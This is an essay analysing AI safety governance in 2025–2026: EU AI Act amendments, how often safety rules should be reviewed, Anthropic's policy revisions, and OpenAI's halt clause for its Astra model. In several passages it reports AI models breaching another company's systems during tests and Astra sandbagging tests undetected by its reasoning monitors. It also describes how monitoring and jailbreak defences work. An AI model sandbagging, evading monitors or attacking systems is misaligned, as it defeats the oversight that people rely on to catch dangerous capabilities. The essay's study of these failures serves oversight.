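By July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, had added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The law cited an "urgent need" created by the spread of "nudification" apps. The member states' answers may have been reasonable in 2025, but they were a year out of date by the time the Commission published them. The EU could tighten the list so quickly because a suitable bill was already going through Parliament. Without one, the change might have taken much longer.

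The same law postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies meant to check compliance, which made the rules harder to follow than lawmakers had expected. Parliament and the Council adopted the delay on 8 July, less than four weeks before the original date. A date in a law binds companies and regulators only until the legislature changes it, so companies that expected a delay had little incentive to prepare.

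The Act also makes it harder to remove a use from the high-risk list than to add one. The Commission may add a use that is at least as risky as those already listed. To remove one, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not reduce overall protection. Only Parliament and the Council can change the list of banned practices.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must reassess their frameworks every year and send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. There are exceptions to the six-month rule, for example when a model has not changed or when a more capable one will replace it within a month. The reports give officials a chance to notice that a framework has fallen behind before its yearly reassessment.

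### How long can the interval be?

A year between reviews is a common choice in AI policy, and it suits company budgets and board calendars. It fits the pace of AI less well. METR measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If D is the doubling time and T the interval between reviews, both in months, the time horizon grows between reviews by a factor of:

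2^(T/D)

In early 2025, METR's estimate of the doubling time was about seven months. The table compares the two.

| Interval between reviews | Growth with a 7-month doubling time | Growth with a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |

A company that chose a yearly review in early 2025 was accepting that the length of tasks models could complete would roughly triple between reviews. To accept the same growth now, it would need a review every six months. Public models can complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, in a year that figure will be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. A rule that relies on a human checking an agent's work in twenty minutes may make sense now but very little sense a year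 later.

The review itself also takes time. If a committee gathers evidence in October and changes the rule in January, that evidence will be fifteen months old by the next change the following January. The time horizon would have grown 18-fold in those fifteen months. Cutting preparation from three months to one would reduce that growth to about 12-fold, without adding reviews.

These figures are a guide to how fast a rule might age, but the pace may change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A task ten times as long is also not ten times as dangerous. A rule about locking the server room may need no change for years, but a list of tests for dangerous abilities can be out of date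 in months. A company with twenty safety rules could rank them by how much they depend on what models can do, and review only the most dependent ones every quarter.

When reviews are frequent, staff may prepare them badly, which is the reason Anthropic gave for lengthening the interval between its rounds of testing. Frequent reviews also create more chances to loosen a rule by mistake. The 64% risk that a committee wrongly drops a rule over five years of quarterly decisions falls to 23% if it decides only once a year. A company can avoid much of this added risk by using quarterly reviews only to tighten rules and loosening them only at the yearly review.

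### When a date needs a trigger

A surprise is equally likely to come at any point between two reviews, so with yearly reviews it takes six months on average before people have to consider it. At the current pace, the time horizon grows about threefold in six months. If waiting that long could allow serious harm, and people could see a warning sign first, the rule needs a trigger as well as a review date. For the AI agent's approval rule, one trigger could be any approved change that destroys customer data. If nobody can name an early sign worth watching for, more frequent reviews would work better.

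A trigger also needs a date, in case its test saturates or nobody keeps the count it depends on. A company could review its rule when METR's estimate of the time horizon has doubled since the last review or after six months, whichever comes first. Reviews would then come sooner if progress sped up, without anyone rewriting the review clause, and the six-month limit would still apply if METR stopped publishing estimates.

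Laws can have a similar device, called a sunset clause. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) distinguishes clauses that end a law on a set date from those that end it when a condition is met, and sorts the conditional ones mainly by how much legal certainty they give. People can plan around a date, but they may be unable to tell when a condition like "the end of the emergency" will be met, or even whether it has been.

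The EU faced this choice when it postponed its high-risk rules. The Commission first proposed that the rules for stand-alone systems start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. The final date was essential because companies help to write the standards, and some would gain from delay. Parliament and the Council preferred certainty and set 2 December 2027 as the start. Companies now know which date to plan for, but the rules can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready sooner. If the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same pressure to postpone as in 2026.

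## What happened when Anthropic revised its safety policy by judgment?

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has no expiry date and no fixed date for reviewing its text. The company's leaders change it when they think it necessary, and did so eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. Other companies have watched these changes closely. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, that the policy was the first frontier safety framework and that eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026.

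The original policy relied on *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), sets of protections that become stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic's models of 2023 needed only ASL-2. ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and theft, mainly to stop people with modest skills from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. If a model was going to reach a new level before the protections were ready, the company would pause the model's development and release.

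### Eight revisions in less than three years

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a reason for most of the changes. Anthropic does not classify the changes as loosening or tightening, so the labels below are debatable.

| Version | Main change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of three | Loosening | Frequent deadlines crowded out better tests |
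| 2.0 | A model that can copy itself and survive alone prompts more tests, not automatic protections | Loosening | This level of ability did not call for ASL-3 |
| 2.0 | New threshold for AI research ability | Tightening | Such ability could bring rapid, unpredictable advances |
| 2.0 | Wider exception to the pause if rivals go ahead | Loosening | None in the changelog |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tightening | To clarify when models need more than ASL-3 |
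| 2.1 | No promise to write the next level's tests in advance | Loosening | It added needless complexity |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer insiders | Loosening | These insiders barely affect the risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No commitment to pause alone | Loosening | Pausing alone may leave the world less safe |
| 3.0 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | Tightening | More openness, and pressure to make progress |
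| 3.1, April 2026 | AI research threshold reworded | Clarification, partly substantive | To match the original intent |
| 3.2, April 2026 | A separate trust may request outside reviews | Tightening | None in the changelog |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons redefined | Mixed | To track the feared harm better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold harder to reach | Loosening | To capture only the start of runaway progress |
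| 3.4 | Fewer staff must receive the full risk reports | Loosening | Some details are too sensitive |

Most of the changes that tightened the policy added to what Anthropic had to measure or publish, while most of those that loosened it reduced how often Anthropic had to measure or what it had to do after a bad result.

Anthropic had committed to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, so its first ASL-3 model would have required finished tests for ASL-4. It dropped this commitment in version 2.1 of the policy on 31 March 2025, shortly before it fell due, and released the model on 22 May.

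Some revisions, like the one in May 2026, are hard to classify as stricter or looser. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. The May revision made the threshold stricter by lowering the required damage to the level of Covid-19, but also looser by counting only models that can stand in for a world-leading specialist.

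### Three days late

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls. One was that it had finished its latest full round of tests three days after the three-month limit. The company said the extra days had improved the tests, and it then moved to the six-month interval.

Some tests also omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to show the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for between the current model and a dangerous one. It had also replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, though the policy's text could be read as requiring an update.

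Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps. For the other three shortfalls, it changed the policy by lengthening the interval, dropping the fixed margin and clarifying the wording on replacement tests.

The three-day delay was trivial, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, but the company responded by allowing about ninety more days between rounds of testing. A waiver for that one round would have covered the delay, and Anthropic could then have considered separately whether three months was too short in general. It may well have been, since hurried tests can miss dangerous abilities. But the published explanation has no figures on how much worse the hurried tests were, so outsiders had to trust the company's judgment.

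The longer interval also became riskier because models now improve much more in six months than they did in early 2025. Anthropic has since replaced the interval with a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

### A footnote eight days before a launch

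ASL-3 includes a security standard that specifies which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. At first, the standard explicitly excluded one kind of insider, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff controlled by a foreign government with advanced methods. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution because it could no longer make a strong argument that the model's biological risks were low.

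Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. The danger ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that defeats the safeguards on many kinds of request, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. For the threshold on AI research, the danger was that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which does not depend on theft.

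The second reason is sound, but the first is weaker. One employee who stole the weights could publish them, and many people would then have the model without safeguards. Having few possible thieves makes a theft less likely but would not limit the harm from one.

The explanation also leaves out why Anthropic made the change that week. The company may have reviewed the standard before its first use and found a mistake in it. Or it may have found that it could not meet the standard in time. Outsiders would see the same footnote in either case. If Anthropic could not yet protect the model from insiders, it could have launched under a published six-month waiver, which would have kept the standard in place and made the gap public.

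Anthropic now regards insiders as a serious danger as models become more capable. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that every developer be able to stop even malicious staff with the highest access, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to do this itself if other developers don't.

### Dropping the commitment to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections but moved stronger ones, such as security against theft by governments, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause.

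The main argument for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic paused and others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could meet the highest standards alone. RAND has described its top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

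Nobody knows the real probabilities, but an invented example shows which ones matter. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if Anthropic stays at the front without the protections it wanted, and 10% if it pauses and a careless rival takes the lead. A pause might also shock governments and other companies into acting together, which would cut the risk to 2%. Pausing is safer only if the chance of such joint action is above 62.5%. If the rival is only slightly more careless, and the risk under its lead is 6%, the chance needs to be above only 25%. A company that overestimates how reckless its rivals are may therefore continue when it should pause, and it has commercial reasons to overestimate this.

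The old policy also gave Anthropic a strong incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have forced it to adopt very expensive protections or stop. The written threshold therefore helped to cause the motivated reasoning that makes judgment unreliable.

Critics objected that Anthropic had made an unconditional promise conditional when keeping it began to require sacrifices. Anthropic's own account supports part of this. The company met ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", expected the next levels to be much harder, and dropped the commitment before reaching them. A promise to pause was also supposed to withstand competition, so by Holton's test for resolutions, competition was a poor reason to drop it.

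But the promise always had an exception. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 made the exception much wider. It now applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. So the commitment had already lost much of its force in October 2024. The change was in a footnote, and the changelog did not list it among the notable changes. Williams and Freund say that many people still regarded the commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

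Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first but became more positive after studying the new policy. They compare three options: keeping the commitment and actually pausing, keeping it and using the exception when the time came, or dropping it openly and adding other measures. They prefer the last because they think being honest about constraints is better than making a promise the company would not keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also value the new risk reports, which explain the company's reasons for going ahead and cover models that only its staff can use.

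Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open. Under the new system, Anthropic largely assesses itself, since it sets its safety goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest promises it could easily have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. Their overall verdict depends on what Anthropic and other companies do next.

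### Could Anthropic have written the exit in 2023?

There was a fourth option, which was to keep the commitment to pause and write a better exception. In 2023, Anthropic could have allowed itself to pass a threshold without the required protections only if:

- another company had already released a model past the same threshold without equivalent protections;
- someone outside Anthropic had examined the evidence and agreed;
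- Anthropic told its staff, the government and the public that it was going ahead without protections it considered necessary;
- the permission lapsed after six months unless Anthropic showed that the conditions still held.

Anthropic already had the knowledge this required in 2023. People already worried about a race between careful and careless developers, and METR, which helped devise this kind of policy, was advising companies to include a clause allowing some flexibility in that situation. METR also wanted any company that used such a clause to state openly that its work was no longer safe.

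It would have been harder to foresee how unclear the thresholds would be. Anthropic had expected a model to cross a threshold in a way that would persuade governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available before such studies end. A general default could have covered this even if Anthropic had not predicted the details. For example, the policy could have treated a model as past a threshold whenever Anthropic could not rule that out. Anthropic did much the same when it activated ASL-3.

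With a written exit, people could also have asked whether its conditions had been met. In version 3.0, Anthropic said that a situation in which careful developers fall behind reckless ones "has not yet arisen" but looked likely. It therefore gave up the commitment because of a forecast. Under the clause above, it would have had to wait until a rival released such a model. Anthropic might reply that waiting would have kept its staff working towards standards it no longer thought achievable.

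The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in some circumstances, but the default has changed from pausing to continuing. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to pause unless it could point to a rival going ahead without equivalent protections. Now it may continue unless it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make a strong case for their own safety. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell, and in those cases the new policy usually won't lead to a pause where the old one usually would have.

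### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic uses a threshold to mark the start of dramatic *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors at an ever faster rate. On 10 February 2026, it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold as then defined. It also wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Had the model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing harmful goals and explain how it had dealt with them. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the safety policy removed both that definition and the requirement, although Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

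| In force from | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic (a higher threshold covers dramatic acceleration) |
| February 2026 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year |
| April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects twice the progress it would expect without significant help from AI |
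| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice the fastest extended pace seen without such help, and further acceleration must be likely rather than possible |

After readers asked what it meant to fit two years of progress into one, Anthropic clarified the phrase in the April change, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). It meant doubling the progress of AI, not the productivity of researchers. If more computing power and better methods normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, doubled progress would produce an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in the same time.

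The July change made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose AI had never improved by more than 10 points a year without AI's help, and a chip shortage would now limit it to 5 without that help. If AI tools raised the pace to 11, progress would be more than twice what it would otherwise have been, which could have met the April definition. It would not meet the July one, because 11 is far below 20, twice the previous maximum. Anthropic's reason was that steady progress need not become runaway progress, since the shortage might keep offsetting the help from AI. That is reasonable for a threshold about runaway progress, but a company in this position would depend heavily on AI to do its research, and the policy would require less of it than before.

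The new wording took effect on 8 July, when Anthropic was already close to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures and thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In the ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 means a 76-fold improvement instead of 81-fold, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to reliably tell the two apart.

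Anthropic declared the threshold met in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. The first version, dated 26 October, warned, according to Zinner, that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, Anthropic added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

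In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a safety document dated the day before, Anthropic had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, and since April the policy has let Anthropic act on expected as well as observed progress.

Acting on a forecast allows an earlier response, because tests can show that progress has sped up only after the research behind a new model is finished. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and its redactions prevented METR from discussing its forecasts publicly. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company selling shares can be sued for leaving out important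 risks, and Anthropic may have disclosed the decision more for that reason than because of its safety policy.

Under the old policy, a model that crossed the higher of the 2025 thresholds would have required protections that Anthropic had yet to define, and a pause if they weren't ready. Under the current policy, Anthropic must work on ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and report on its progress. If a risk report on such a model has important parts blacked out, Anthropic must also get an outside review of the report.

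Anthropic made the declaration once admitting to crossing a threshold no longer threatened to stop its work. That timing fits the company's claim that the old policy discouraged honesty, but it fits the critics' view equally well, because by then the company risked little by admitting it.

### The delay of November 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower improvement in AI models so that safety work could keep up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would not do most of this alone. On 30 November, however, twenty days after the declaration, Amodei announced that the company had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Rojas (2026),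 in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had paused. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training, as did Rojas, who added that current models would stay available. A pause in releases would affect customers at once, while a delay in training would not affect them until months later, when the model would otherwise have been available.

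Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

The delay is good evidence that people using their judgment will sometimes tighten a safety rule or hold back when no rule requires it. Anthropic had said in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and it used that freedom within eight months. Public criticism may have contributed to the decision. In the weeks before the delay, a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

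The delay is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a long or costly pause. The company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors did not seem to expect the delay to hurt it. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced the delay, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though it says Anthropic would stop if the company came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

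The old commitment linked a pause to specific protections, though many of them were vague. The new delay can continue past January if Anthropic judges its own progress to be unsatisfactory.

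## What happened when an OpenAI model reached a limit written in advance?

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when none of its models had yet reached the levels where keeping the commitment would have been burdensome. OpenAI kept a similar limit in its Preparedness Framework, and about six months later one of its models reached it.

### The halt clause

Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A High model makes a known danger considerably worse, while a Critical one brings a danger with no precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of these things without a person guiding each step:

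- find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them;
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, since someone could steal it or it could do damage on its own before release. For Critical models, OpenAI also said it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

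No such standard existed. The framework's appendix on safeguards gives details only for High models, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model went further. The halt clause was a sensible default in case a model passed High before the standard was written, because work would stop even if everyone forgot about the standard. But OpenAI itself would write the standard that ended the halt, and the clause did not specify how strict it had to be or require OpenAI to publish it. The meaning of "development" was also vague. It can hardly cover all use of a model, because testing a model's safeguards requires running it.

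The expected update had no date or trigger. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. If the framework had required OpenAI to publish a Critical standard within 90 days of that deployment, the standard would have been due in May, about three months before OpenAI needed it. A yearly review was also due by April 2026, but OpenAI only had to "review and potentially update" the text. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

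The other two Critical thresholds have the same halt clause and lack the same standard. One sign that a model is Critical in AI self-improvement is that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustains this for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would go through about three generations before this sign triggered a halt. The framework also has an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, but people could argue for a long time about whether they had seen one.

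### From 7 August to the release

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Astra was not involved. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its latest tests that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

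| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's view of Astra | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Might be Critical | OpenAI pauses Astra work that does not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Might be Critical | Some Astra training continues, but much other work and the largest planned training run are on hold |
| 28 August | No new announcement | The large run restarts |
| 1 September | Critical | OpenAI judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
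| 3 September | Critical | The release begins |

The new controls included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Automated systems look for signs of behaviour such as unauthorised access or data theft, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting them. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a good default for a small rule because nobody has to argue for the pause before it begins. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

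OpenAI based the Critical rating on several kinds of test. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built attacks on both.

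OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

### Did OpenAI keep to the text?

On a reading that favours OpenAI, the company did more than it had promised. The halt clause applies to a model that has reached Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI knew only that Astra might have reached it. The company still tightened security and told the public within a day. By the time it was sure, it had worked out the safeguards and no longer had a reason to halt. OpenAI also interpreted the threshold fairly strictly, since the expert tests it described covered one browser and one operating system,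 whereas the framework refers to "many" systems.

The same dates support a more critical reading. OpenAI declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient in a single announcement, so if the halt clause takes effect only with that declaration, it never applied. Some training and testing of Astra continued in the 25 days before the announcement, and the large run, for future versions of Astra, restarted four days before it. None of OpenAI's three announcements in this period mentions the halt clause, and the first lists steps to ensure that "further development of this model happens safely and securely". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, understood the framework as a commitment to pause development once a model reached the threshold, which a partial slowdown would not satisfy.

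It is also hard to say whether OpenAI published a Critical standard before work resumed, partly because some Astra work never stopped. OpenAI's two August posts, both published before the large run restarted, list types of control, such as isolating risky work from the internet and monitoring Astra whenever it uses tools. But OpenAI did not add a Critical standard to the framework, and outsiders can't check most of the listed controls.

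OpenAI can defend its actions by the clause's wording, but the critics' reading fits the clause's purpose better. If a limit takes effect only when a company announces that it has reached it, the company can avoid the limit by announcing late. OpenAI had foreseen a period of doubt, since the framework requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical. It could have required the halt to begin as soon as it could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Anthropic took a similar approach to ASL-3 in 2025. It is hard to dispute that OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical and did not do so.

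### What the limit changed

The threshold and the Hugging Face incident affected OpenAI at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. In September, OpenAI linked the two-week pause in reinforcement learning to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, in the days before the announcement about Astra, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research". The slowdown therefore probably began before anyone at OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical.

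The threshold more clearly caused some narrower changes. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored Astra whenever it used tools, but required this for other capable models only in reinforcement learning and tests. It also applied its strictest security rules to work with Astra. OpenAI gave the possible Critical rating as the reason for both changes.

Anthropic, a rough comparison, had also found that its models had breached real systems during tests, but it no longer had a commitment to pause. In August, it said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Only OpenAI, which had a written limit, slowed down then, which is what we would expect if written limits matter. But two companies are very weak evidence, and in November Anthropic delayed a training run for at least six weeks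 without any rule requiring it.

The written limit also left the most important decision, whether the safeguards were good enough, to OpenAI's judgment. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it doesn't define what counts as sufficient. When version 2 came out, the blog ailabwatch called it clearly better than version 1 in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, but said the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

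In tests designed to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would still have released it at 80%. If each trick has an 8.5% chance of working, and attempts are independent, someone who tries five has a 36% chance of at least one success. OpenAI has other defences, including filters and account monitoring, which should stop many of the attempts that get past the model. Whether these defences together are enough depends on how much risk is acceptable, which the framework doesn't specify.

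Chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on, also works less well on Astra than on its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it. This is a serious problem for any limit that depends on tests, because a model that hides its ability may never appear to reach the threshold. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and overall the company found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting.

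OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on such questions, and they depend on staff who understand the risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, a few weeks before the company reached its view on Astra. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### The rewrite

OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework. Models were approaching or reaching its thresholds, and most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The company wanted the new version to combine its safeguards for training and release, and planned to involve outside organisations.

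In late September, OpenAI published initial guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument about the risks of a system such as an aircraft or a nuclear plant. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, and that these should ideally be as thorough as safety cases. At that point, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices. If the framework includes this requirement, OpenAI would have to produce these documents for every run, whether or not a model had crossed a threshold.

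No revised framework seems to have appeared by early December, three months after Astra's release. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine posts from 7 October to 9 November, and none is a new version of the framework. One announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from research to release.

It is reasonable to take time over a rewrite, because OpenAI learned a lot from Astra about which controls are practical, and a standard rushed out in August might have been poor. But a Critical standard written afterwards will probably resemble what OpenAI did for Astra, so Astra would be unlikely to fail it. Researchers have the same problem when they choose a trial's main outcome after seeing the data.

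OpenAI could have published its August requirements as an interim Critical standard that lapsed after six months. The halt clause would then apply again if the rewrite was not finished, giving staff a strong reason to finish it. California's law might also put some pressure on the company. But it is unclear whether a court would enforce the halt clause, because OpenAI wrote a separate document to meet its legal duties and describes the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond the law.

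### The clause on rivals

The framework also has a clause that allows OpenAI to loosen safeguards, but OpenAI did not invoke it when it announced Astra. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards for that kind of ability. It must first judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully rise, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

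OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards reduce risk less once a dangerous system is available elsewhere. If anyone can get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, a refusal from OpenAI's model prevents little harm and still gets in the way of legitimate researchers. This argument makes sense for misuse, because an attacker can switch to another model. It is much weaker for the danger that a model acts against its developer's wishes, because a rival's badly controlled model does not make it safer to leave OpenAI's own model unmonitored. The clause covers both dangers, although an honest assessment of the overall risk should show this difference.

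The clause is stricter in one respect than the exception in Anthropic's 2024 policy. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has passed a threshold, whereas Anthropic could use its exception even when a rival was only about to pass one. But nobody outside OpenAI has to agree, and the permission has no expiry date. If the rival later adds good safeguards, the clause does not require OpenAI to restore its own.

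One objection is that the clause lets the least careful developer set the minimum for everyone else. If a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet the requirement to stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI included that requirement to avoid a race to the bottom, and it does prevent OpenAI from copying a careless rival.

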